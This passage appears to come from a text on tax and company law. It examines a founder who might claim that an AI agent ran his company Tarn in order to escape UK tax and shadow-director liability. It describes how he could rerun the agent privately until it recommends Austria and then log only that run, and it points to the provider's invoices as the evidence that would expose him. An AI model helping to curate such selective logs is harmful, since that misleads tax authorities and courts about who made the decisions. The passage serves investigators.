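The founder has the opposite incentive if he is really in charge. If HMRC believes the agent ran Tarn, he can argue that nobody managed it from Britain. If the company fails, he can also argue that the directors were following the agent, not him, so he wasn't a shadow director.

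He could create the evidence without giving the agent an order. Suppose he wants Tarn to expand into Austria. He could run the agent on the question in private until it recommends Austria, then put only that run in the company's log. The agent chose Austria in five of the inspector's 20 reruns, so he would need about four attempts on average. The log would then show the agent choosing Austria without instructions from anyone. The best evidence against him would come from the model provider, whose records or invoices might show four runs where the company's log has one.

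Investigators can also consider who benefits from a statement. A director who admits that she never read the papers exposes herself to a legal claim, so she is probably telling the truth, unless she is protecting somebody. The founder's statement that the AI decided everything could save him a large tax bill, so the inspector should see the provider's records before she believes it.
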